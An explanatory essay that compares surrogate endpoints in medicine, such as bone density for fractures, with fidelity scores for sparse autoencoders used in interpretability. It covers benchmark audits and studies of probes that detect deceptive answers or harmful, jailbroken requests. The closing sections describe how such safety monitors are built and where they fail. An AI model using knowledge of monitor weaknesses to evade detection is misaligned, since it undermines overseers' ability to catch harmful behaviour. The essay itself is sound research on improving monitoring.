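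Fleming calls the step from statins to torcetrapib "bridging", which means using a surrogate validated on one kind of treatment to judge another that may work differently. An audience member asked whether studying treatments with diverse mechanisms would make a surrogate safer. Fleming agreed, but pointed out that cholesterol had seemed to have such support until torcetrapib.

### Fluoride and brittle bone

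Doctors use a low-dose X-ray scan to measure bone mineral density, the amount of mineral in a bone. Women with denser bones have fewer fractures. In a four-year trial, 202 women with osteoporosis all took calcium, plus either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thighbone.

The women on fluoride did not have fewer spinal fractures, and they had more fractures elsewhere. Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues followed 50 of them for up to six years in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women* and found that spinal density kept rising by about 8.7% a year, so more years of scans would only have made the treatment look better. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) later reviewed fluoride trials in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* and concluded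 that higher doses increased the risk of fractures outside the spine without preventing spinal fractures.

According to a history of BMD as a surrogate by the think tank IFP, fluoride replaces part of the mineral crystal in bone, which makes the tissue denser but more brittle. A density scan measures how much mineral is present but can't detect that the mineral has become weaker. After the fluoride results, BMD lost credibility with regulators, and from the mid-1990s companies had to run large fracture trials to get osteoporosis drugs approved.

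### Fleming and DeMets's four reasons for failure

In 1996, Fleming and David DeMets set out four ways in which a surrogate can mislead. Fleming's Institute of Medicine talk supplies examples of each:

- The surrogate is off the causal path. Prostate-specific antigen helps doctors detect prostate cancer and judge its likely course, but it doesn't drive the disease, so a treatment that lowers it need not help the patient.
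- The disease has several causal paths, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate. An antibiotic may clear resistant bacteria from the gut but leave them on the skin, from where they can still infect the blood. The surrogate then exaggerates the benefit.
- The treatment bypasses the surrogate's path. Gamma-interferon reduced serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder, but had no effect on the surrogate, a measure of how well their cells killed bacteria. A trial that relied on the surrogate would have rejected a good drug.
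- The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease process. Fleming puts encainide and flecainide here.

Fluoride fits best under the last heading because it changed the quality of the bone as well as the amount. Torcetrapib probably belongs there too, but this is a guess because the cause of death is not known.

Fleming's clearest example of a treatment's own effects is a randomized trial of the drug Epogen in patients with kidney failure. These patients have too few red blood cells, which a standard dose partly corrects. Within both the standard-dose and high-dose groups, each 10-point increase in hematocrit, the percentage of the blood that consists of red cells, went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so from this correlation one would have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death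 rate was 30% higher, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

Blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes shows that one surrogate can fail in several ways. Troglitazone lowered blood sugar but damaged the liver. Muraglitazar and rosiglitazone also lowered it but appeared to cause more heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In the ACCORD trial, aggressively lowering blood sugar to normal increased mortality.

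Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the surrogate captures everything a treatment does. A diabetes drug that reduces heart attacks by the 20% its effect on blood sugar predicts may also have a separate benefit and a separate harm that cancel out. A similar drug with the same harm but not the separate benefit would then do worse than its effect on blood sugar predicts.

### How bone density recovered

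On December 19, 2025, the FDA qualified bone mineral density (BMD) as a surrogate for fractures, which means any developer can use it for the stated purpose without negotiating its use again. According to IFP, BMD was the first surrogate endpoint to complete the formal program that Congress created in 2016.

The evidence came from the SABRE project, which pooled past trials of osteoporosis drugs. In *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024) used data on 122,235 participants in 22 placebo-controlled trials. For each trial, they calculated how much more hip bone density rose on the drug than on placebo, and how much the drug reduced fractures. They then measured the association between the two across trials. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the surrogate threshold effect,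 the smallest difference in bone density that predicts fewer fractures.

| Fracture type | Fractures in 24-month analysis | R², density at 12 months | R², density at 24 months | Threshold at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 4,402 | 0.59 | 0.73 [0.33, 0.84] | 1.43% |
| Outside the spine | 6,440 | 0.27 | 0.53 [0.11, 0.72] | 2.13% |
| Hip | 837 | 0.27 | 0.41 [0.02, 0.65] | 3.07% |

Vilaca and colleagues cite 0.65 as a reasonable minimum for R², though there is no agreed standard. Hip density at 24 months meets that minimum for spinal fractures but not for the other two types in the table. R² is lowest for hip fractures, which are also the most dangerous. About a quarter of patients die within a year of breaking a hip. The low R² is presumably due in part to the rarity of hip fractures, which makes each trial's estimate of the drug's effect on them noisy. But according to IFP, even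 diastolic blood pressure, which researchers have long accepted as a stand-in for stroke, falls below the minimum, at 0.58.

After torcetrapib, the worry is that the association between bone density and fractures won't hold for a new kind of drug. Most drugs in the pooled trials slow the breakdown of bone. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) compared the association across all drugs with the association for these drugs alone. They found little difference and concluded that density predicts fractures however a drug works. That conclusion is too strong because, for spinal fractures at 24 months, they compared 14 trials with 12 of those same trials, so the results could hardly have differed much.

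The checks on individual trials are more convincing. Romosozumab, which builds bone and slows its loss, raised hip density by about 6% in a year, far more than any other drug, and its effect on fractures still fell within the predicted range. In three trials where patients took a bone-building drug and then one that slows bone loss, density rose by more than the thresholds and fractures fell significantly. One hormone drug raised density by less than the threshold for clinical fractures (those outside the spine plus spinal fractures that cause symptoms), and it did not reduce those fractures.

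None of the 22 placebo-controlled trials tested fluoride. Its 12% BMD gain at the neck of the thighbone is about four times the 3.07% threshold for hip fractures, although the measurements differ in site and duration. By that threshold, fluoride would have looked like an excellent drug. IFP replies that fluoride was exceptional because it altered the bone mineral directly, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act through the cells that build and break down bone. Developers must also now show in animals that denser bone is stronger before they test a drug in people. This is a good reason to trust BMD for most new drugs, but the surrogate depends on a separate test of bone strength to catch drugs that make bone denser without making it stronger.

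BMD also doesn't measure harms outside the skeleton. Odanacatib reduced fractures about as much as its effect on density predicted, but Merck abandoned it after a trial program with more than 16,000 women because it increased the risk of stroke. IFP expects a trial based on density to need only 500 to 1,000 patients. If a drug raised the share of patients who have a stroke from 1% to 1.4% (invented figures), a trial with 16,000 women in two equal groups would have about 112 strokes on the drug and 80 on placebo. A trial with 800 women would have five or six on the drug and four on placebo, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

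### Progression-free survival in two cancers

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. It was an excellent surrogate for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer until better follow-up drugs became available, but the association between the two across trials is much weaker in advanced breast cancer.

One likely reason is how long patients live after progression. Overall survival is progression-free survival plus survival after progression. Suppose a drug delays progression by 3 months and has no other effect, in a trial with 250 patients per group. If patients live for 6 months on average after progression, and individual times vary by about as much as the average, chance typically makes the two groups' survival after progression differ by about 0.5 months. The observed gain in overall survival will then be close to 3 months. If patients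 live for 24 months on average after progression, the typical chance difference is about 2.1 months, and the observed gain could easily be anywhere from −1 to 7 months.

Longer survival after progression also leaves more time for other treatments. If patients in the control group then receive the new drug, the two groups may live equally long even though the drug works. A weak association can therefore understate what a drug does for patients who get no further treatment, but it is still a good reason not to use progression-free survival to predict overall survival under current care. Buyse and colleagues caution that trial data can't confirm more specific biological explanations, such as treatments acting differently on the original tumor and on its spread.

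Surrogate endpoints have worked better in early colon cancer. After surgery, about half of patients whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes relapse and die within five years. In a pooled analysis of 18 trials, which Fleming described in his Institute of Medicine talk, treatments that delayed or prevented recurrence improved survival in proportion. But Fleming concluded that surrogates "tend to work best where you need them the least". In this disease, recurrence comes so soon before death that using it as the endpoint saves only a modest amount of time.

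### What validation required

BMD is a partial exception to that rule, since it could replace fracture trials that enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people and often cost more than $500 million. One trial showed that fluoride could raise density without preventing fractures, but it took many trials to show that density predicts fractures across drugs. Even with 14 trials, the confidence interval for spinal fractures runs from 0.33 to 0.84. The trials also had to include drugs with different effects, since R² means little if every drug works about equally well. In the pooled trials, the gain in hip density over placebo after 12 months ranged from 0.84% to 6.02%.

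The SABRE researchers had each participant's data, not only the published averages, so they could apply the same definitions to every trial. They converted readings from different brands of scanner to a common scale and standardized what counted as a fracture, for example by excluding fractures from major accidents where trials had recorded the cause. Dennis Black, one of the project's leaders, told UCSF, his university, that they eventually gathered data from about 15 companies, covering 52 randomized trials and 160,000 patients.

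This was slow work, even though density scans had been routine since the 1980s and the trials already existed. The project began in 2013 and submitted its first proposal to the FDA in 2018. IFP found that most of that delay came from tracking down data that had changed owners and negotiating legal terms for its release. The project cost about $2 million, a tiny fraction of the price of one fracture trial. Companies still gave it low priority, because a validated surrogate helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it.

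The approved use covers only the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, in late-stage (phase 3) trials of new treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. An earlier proposal in the FDA's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* suggested a minimum increase, for example 3%. Most of the pooled data came from postmenopausal women, and none of the participants had taken osteoporosis drugs before, so Vilaca and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other groups. The thresholds also apply to the difference between the averages of two groups in a trial, so a doctor can't use them to tell whether a drug is working in a particular patient.

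## Turning the clinical criteria into tests for interpretability metrics

The SABRE researchers asked whether drugs that raised bone density more also prevented more fractures. Interpretability researchers can ask the same question about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with a change of SAE design in place of the drug. Fidelity is a useful surrogate to the extent that the change in fidelity score from one design to another predicts the change in performance on a safety task.

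| Medicine | Interpretability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A change of method | Replacing TopK with Matryoshka at the same L0 |
| Trial | One comparison of two methods on a given model and layer | Both designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B |
| Surrogate endpoint | A fidelity score | Variance explained |
| True outcome | Performance on a safety task | Share of deceptive answers that a probe catches |

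Suppose that in comparison i the new method explains 77% of the variance instead of 80%, and a probe on its latents catches 74% of deceptive answers instead of 70%. The effect on the surrogate, α(i), is −3 points, and the effect on the true outcome, β(i), is +4 points. With enough comparisons, researchers can fit the regression

β(i) = θ₀ + θ₁ × α(i) + error

Its R² measures the between-method association, the counterpart of trial-level R² in medicine.

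Companies that run experiments on their websites and apps have borrowed this approach. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses past experiments to pick short-term measures that track a long-term outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models, treating each change to the product as a trial. For example, an automated judge may agree with people about individual answers even though improvements in its scores don't predict improvements for users. Schultzberg also proves that Prentice's criteria can hold within every experiment while effects on the surrogate give no information about effects on the outcome, and that the reverse can happen.

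### Where the analogy strains

The nearest equivalent to a patient in a clinical trial is a single trained SAE, and many comparisons include only one of each design. Researchers don't need random assignment to make the groups alike, because they can train both designs on the same activations in the same order. But the starting weights still vary by chance, so a fair comparison needs several training runs per design.

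Such comparisons are cheap by medical standards. Adam Karvonen, who co-led SAEBench, estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B costs about $1 in computing. Running all of SAEBench's tests on one SAE of that size takes nearly two hours on a consumer graphics card.

Independent comparisons are harder to get. Seven designs make 21 pairs, but only six of the differences are independent, since the other 15 can be calculated from those six. Repeating the comparison at another layer of the same model adds less independent evidence than repeating it on a new model. A few unusual designs can also dominate the regression. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) found this problem in an archive of 262 online experiments, where a few had much larger effects on the proxy than the others. For a typical proxy, the archive provided only about as much information as ten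 equally informative experiments.

The most serious difference is that the "true outcomes" are usually benchmarks. A test of whether latents can identify professions is itself a surrogate for detecting deception, so a metric that correlates with the test may not correlate with deception detection. If fidelity correlates at 0.7 with a benchmark, and the benchmark correlates at 0.7 with deception detection, the correlation between fidelity and deception detection could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.

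### Why checkpoints of one run are weak evidence

Researchers can save an SAE at several points during training and check whether fidelity and task performance rise together. This within-method association can be nearly perfect even when the method with the highest fidelity is not the best at the task. The table gives an invented example.

| Training tokens | Method A: variance explained | Method A: probe accuracy | Method B: variance explained | Method B: probe accuracy |
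|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 70% | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| 150 million | 75% | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| 500 million | 78% | 79% | 83% | 75% |

Within each method, higher fidelity goes with higher accuracy. But method B has the higher fidelity and the lower accuracy at every checkpoint, so a developer who used fidelity to choose between the methods would pick the less accurate one.

Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs at six points between 0 and 500 million training tokens and found that many scores reached most of their final value by 50 million. Almost any two of those scores would be correlated across the checkpoints because training affects both, much as age affects both a child's height and vocabulary. Comparing several fully trained SAEs that differ only in random seed would remove this common cause, but it would not show what happens when the design changes.

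### SAEBench's SAEs and metrics

SAEBench comes closer to a set of trials. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training. They used three dictionary sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and target L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained each SAE on activations from one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The benchmark has eight metrics.

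| Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can use its description of a latent to pick out passages where the latent fires |
| Sparse probing | A classifier that reads one, two or five latents can recognize a profession, language or topic |
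| Feature absorption (reversed) | The latent for a general concept fires even when a more specific latent also applies |
| RAVEL | Changing latents alters one fact about a city or person without altering others |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deleting a few latents stops a biased classifier from using an irrelevant trait |
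| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deleting the latents for one category harms the classifier for that category but not the others |

Absorption is a side effect of sparsity. An SAE might have one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general one off. The general latent then activates on most S words but not on a few, for no obvious reason. A latent for deception could similarly miss a kind of lie that has its own latent.

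For SCR, the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then delete the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. Suppose its accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%. Deleting the latents has recovered 12 of the 30 points between the biased and unbiased classifiers, so the score is 0.4.

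TPP uses several classifiers, for example one for each of five professions. If deleting the latents for "dentist" lowers the accuracy of the dentist classifier by 12 points and the accuracy of the others by an average of 2 points, the score is 0.10.

### What SAEBench found about fidelity

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best fidelity on Gemma-2-2B, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. But Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. These advantages were clearest for the largest dictionaries and for an L0 between about 40 and 200. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce absorption, used SAEBench's code and also found weaker fidelity for Matryoshka, the only design it tested that fell short on loss recovered.

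Changing the dictionary size is also a treatment, and fidelity was again a poor predictor. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most. Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which range from 16,000 to 1 million latents, showed the same trade-off.

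ReLU SAEs had the lowest fidelity, measured by loss recovered, and also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. On these other metrics, Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to distinguish between the newer designs that aim for better reconstruction. A developer could therefore have used fidelity to reject ReLU SAEs, but not to choose among the newer designs.

These results come mainly from one layer of one model. On Pythia-160M, the fidelity trends were similar, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the tests to work. They also found that simpler methods without an SAE outperformed SAEs on several of the tasks, so the SAE design that scores highest on a benchmark may not be the best method for the task.

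Even the direction of an effect can depend on how the SAEs were trained. In the December 2024 version of the benchmark, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After the researchers improved their training of ReLU SAEs, these had the most absorption. The earlier ReLU SAEs probably had less because many of their latents never fired.

### An audit of the outcomes

A surrogate can't be validated against an unreliable outcome. In May 2026, David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, examined its metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* covers RAVEL, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and two forms of sparse probing, the original with five datasets and a newer version called sae-probes with 113. It leaves out absorption and unlearning.

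Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed of the test, so any variation in the scores is noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor is this large because both scores contain noise and five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

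Next, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tracked their scores during training. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and checked whether SAEs with better scores had directions closer to those features. The table combines the three tests. For SCR and TPP, the number of latents refers to how many were deleted.

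| Score | Average in repeated tests | Minimum reliable difference | Correlation with true quality | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | Not tested separately | Rises |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | Rises |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable | Rises |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable | Rises |
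| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | Falls for both BatchTopK SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls for all four SAEs |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | Falls for all four SAEs |

With 10 latents, the minimum reliable difference for TPP is larger than its average score. SCR with 10 latents looks better, but it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features. When he changed how often the artificial features fired or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each of these tests used only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

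The decline during training is weaker evidence against these metrics than it seems. Chanin considers it a warning sign because a trained SAE ought to be better than an untrained one. But SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, so expecting more training to always make them more useful partly assumes that fidelity is a good guide to usefulness. Absorption also gets worse with training, and researchers attribute that to the SAEs, not the metric. The tests with known features don't depend on fidelity being a good guide, so they are the better reason to distrust SCR with many latents and TPP with few.

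Even the sounder metrics have trouble separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Only seven of the 34 scores differed clearly between variants: four basic scores, including MSE and variance explained, plus RAVEL's combined score and sae-probes with one and five latents. For nine of the 34, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best with each seed.

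Different metrics also agreed much less about similar SAEs. Rank correlation measures how closely two metrics agree on the order of the SAEs. Averaged over pairs of metrics, it was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but only 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. The correlation was even negative (−0.4) between sparse probing with one latent and with ten. Each set contained only four SAEs, so the individual correlations are very rough, but a developer comparing small changes could get a very different ranking by choosing a different metric.

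### What remains of SAEBench's case against fidelity

The audit removes much of the support for Matryoshka's win on TPP. Its win on SCR is less doubtful, because Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported results for 20 deleted latents, where SCR still tracked the true features in Chanin's main test. They reported a 30–40% advantage for hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption. On an SCR score of about 0.26, 30% would be about 0.08, well above the minimum reliable difference of about 0.03, but that threshold does not include variation between training runs.

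Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL still counts because the combined score is highly repeatable, although nobody has checked that score against known features. The absorption result is also still valid, but Matryoshka SAEs were likely to do well because their nested dictionaries help keep the early latents general, which is what the test measures. The sparse probing result is weaker because the designs had similar scores.

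Random noise in the outcomes makes a real association look weaker, but it is unlikely to put the same lower-fidelity design ahead on several metrics. So SAEBench still provides credible examples, from Matryoshka SAEs and larger dictionaries, in which fidelity and another desirable property moved in opposite directions. It is much less informative about choosing among TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU, where the lack of clear differences could mean that extra fidelity didn't help or that the tests were too noisy to detect a benefit.

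The rankings of Chanin's Matryoshka variants also differ between MSE and sae-probes. The variant with one inner dictionary per step had the lowest MSE for all three seeds, while the variant with two always did best on sae-probes with five latents. Both scores are among the most reliable in the audit, but the same one of four variants would come first for all three seeds by chance one time in 16, so this result is only suggestive.

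Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that each latent wrote the wrong direction. This ruined the reconstruction, but the sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both scores depend on when latents fire, which the decoder doesn't affect. In medical terms, decoder accuracy is not on the causal path to these outcomes. Fidelity could still predict them if designs with better decoders also tend to have better encoders. The score on RAVEL, which writes changes back into the model, fell from 0.697 to 0.290, so fidelity affects it more directly.

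Other work has found a positive association. *MedSAE* (2025) studied SAEs for a model that links medical images with text. SAEs with better reconstruction tended to have latents that matched particular image classes more closely. But the relationship was uneven, and the paper concludes that optimizing sparsity and reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful latents.

### How noise hides a real link

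The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences instead of noise. Suppose the true correlation between gains in fidelity and gains on a task is 0.8, researchers measure fidelity perfectly, and the task score has a reliability of 0.5. Noise then doubles the variance of the task score, which multiplies its standard deviation by √2. Independent noise leaves the covariance with fidelity unchanged, so the observed correlation is

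0.8 / √2 ≈ 0.57

The R² falls from 0.64 to 0.32. By the minimum of 0.65 that Vilaca and colleagues used for bone density, a nearly acceptable surrogate would look like a poor one. If both measures contain independent noise, the general formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fidelity × reliability of outcome)

Schultzberg gives an example in which reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 reduce an R² of 0.6 to 0.24.

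Chanin's results give a rough idea of reliability. Differences between the four Matryoshka variants accounted for 25% of the variance in sae-probes with five latents, 9% in SCR with 10 latents and 5% in sparse probing with one latent. If we treat these shares as reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.40, 0.24 and 0.18, respectively. The shares are probably somewhat too low, because part of the remaining variance is real improvement between checkpoints rather than noise.

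Reliability also depends on how different the SAEs are. Scores for sparse probing with one latent varied 4.2 times as much between the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as between checkpoints. This implies a reliability of up to 0.95, so a true correlation of 0.8 would still appear as about 0.78. Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once, so the real reliability may be lower. Noise is therefore a good explanation for weak associations between similar SAEs, but a much poorer one when the designs differ greatly.

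Averaging over several training runs makes the outcome more reliable. If one run has a reliability of r, the average of n runs has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With four runs, reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the observed correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.72. If reliability starts at 0.09, reaching 0.8 would take about 40 runs.

Running the same methods more times is no substitute for testing more methods. With only seven independent comparisons, an observed correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.93, which is compatible with either a harmful surrogate or an excellent one. With 50 comparisons, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.73. Researchers can correct for noise by dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability, but this widens the interval by the same factor.

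Noise that affects both measures can also create a false association between them. A lucky set of starting weights could give an SAE both better fidelity and better probe accuracy, even if its design is no better than the alternative. Provenzano avoids a similar problem by splitting the customers in each online experiment in half, then measuring the proxy on one half and the long-term outcome on the other. When the same customers supplied both measures, the apparent benefit of choosing by an uncorrected proxy rose from 0.249 to 0.562. With SAEs, researchers could measure fidelity on some training runs and task performance on others.

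### What a validated metric would need

To validate a fidelity score, researchers would first have to specify the kind of method change and the safety task. For example, variance explained might be valid for comparing designs used in steering, but not for choosing a dictionary size for a deception probe. They would also have to hold L0 fixed when comparing designs.

Researchers would then need dozens of comparisons across several unrelated models, with repeated training runs for each method. They should include methods that might not fit the association, such as Matryoshka SAEs and SAEs trained on the model's output. If the designs are all similar, a high R² could fail to hold for a new one, as the evidence from earlier cholesterol drugs failed to hold for torcetrapib. Researchers could adapt the hold-out check that Bujkiewicz and colleagues used, hiding the task results for one model or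 design at a time instead of one trial. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) already compares SAEs in pairs, though with interpretability scores instead of fidelity.

The outcome should be performance on the safety task itself, such as catching deceptive answers of a kind the probe hasn't seen. Researchers would have to show that the task score is repeatable and compare it with the score of a probe on the original activations. Without that comparison, they might validate fidelity as a way to choose between tools that all perform worse than this simpler probe.

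Negative controls would show whether a useless tool scores poorly on the surrogate. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), SAEs for an image model with random weights explained between 59% and 92% of the variance, similar to SAEs for trained models. But classifiers on their latents scored only 0.61–0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with about 0.82–0.85 for the best SAEs on trained models. Part of this gap must come from the random image model, whose activations contain less useful information. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random parts are a more direct control, because they use activations from the same language model as the SAEs they are compared with.

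Researchers should also report a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in variance explained that predicts a better probe with confidence. Suppose each additional point of variance explained raises the predicted share of deceptive answers a probe catches by 0.4 points, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The threshold is then 1.96 × 1.5 / 0.4, or about 7.4 points. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, JumpReLU beat ReLU by 4.6 points of variance explained at almost the same L0, which would be below the threshold in this invented example.

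There may be no score that is good enough. Schultzberg tested the method on 183 experiments from the website Upworthy. The proxy was only weakly associated with the real outcome, although the measurements were precise, and the resulting rule required a full experiment for every change.

A validated score would also need regular checks. Once developers accept or reject designs on fidelity alone, they no longer learn how those designs would have done on the task, so the association could disappear without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes selecting some of these decisions at random and running the full test anyway. For SAEs, that would include building and testing some of the designs rejected on fidelity.

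## Does fidelity predict detection of deception and harmful intent?

Most detection experiments compare a probe on SAE latents with a probe on the original activations. If the SAE probe does worse, a developer learns which probe to use, but not whether an SAE with higher fidelity would have done better. Finding that out requires testing probes on several SAEs that differ in fidelity. Few researchers have done this for any kind of probe, and such tests are hard to find for deception.

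An experiment with a single SAE can still show how much a probe could improve with higher fidelity. A perfect reconstruction would equal the original activation, so the most a probe on the reconstruction could gain is the gap in performance between it and a probe on the original activation.

Many of these experiments report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

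### SAE probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Both methods used Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation on the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs that differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were five classifiers trained on the original activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

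The researchers expected SAE probes to underperform when data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. They hoped for an advantage in harder conditions, where a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might be less likely to learn the wrong pattern. So they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, mislabeled up to half of the training examples, and tested probes on altered text.

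Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then measures it on test data. They did this because picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have overstated the probes' performance. They ran the procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes brought no average improvement at any setting. Noisy labels made the validation data unreliable too, so for that case the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found no advantage.

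SAE probes also tended to generalize worse to altered text in tests on eight tasks, where the changes included translating examples and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A latent that responds to lies in one kind of conversation could similarly fail in another.

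An apparent success for SAEs depended on a weak baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also combine information from several tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues raise the same concern about a study by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes did better on safety-related datasets than baselines that read only one token.

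SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, an established grammar dataset. About 25% of the labels checked were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabeled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Logistic regression could also identify suspicious sentences, but existing websites for browsing latents made the search easier.

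Three further comparisons involved SAEs that differ in fidelity. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, those with a higher L0 (more active latents) gave better probes, while dictionary size made little difference. Increasing either normally improves reconstruction, so higher fidelity predicted better probes when it came from more active latents but was a poor predictor when it came from a larger dictionary.

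The third comparison covered eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka, all trained on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels concluded in their post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks people care about.

This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. It orders the designs by release date rather than fidelity, and SAEBench found that the two latest, P-anneal and Matryoshka, reconstruct worse than TopK or JumpReLU. It also uses each design's best result at any L0, whereas most new designs were justified by better fidelity at the same L0. With only eight designs, the comparison could easily miss a moderate association.

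A commenter on the post argued that even with an ideal SAE, which has no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent, SAE probes might do worse than ordinary probes. For example, using layer 20 for every task puts SAE probes at a disadvantage when a concept is clearest at another layer, because an ordinary probe can combine many weak clues at layer 20 and a probe with 16 latents can't. A reply accepted the point but doubted that it would make much difference. The objection applies only to probes with few latents, not to linear probes on the reconstruction.

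### Harmful intent and the reconstruction test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting harmful user requests, a task closer to safety monitoring. Their training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model past its safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also included requests that only looked harmful, which asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request instead of answering it.

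The probes were trained on 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on the new ones.

No single SAE latent could separate even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could fit them and did well on new prompts of familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on new kinds of prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they thought an ordinary probe would be more likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

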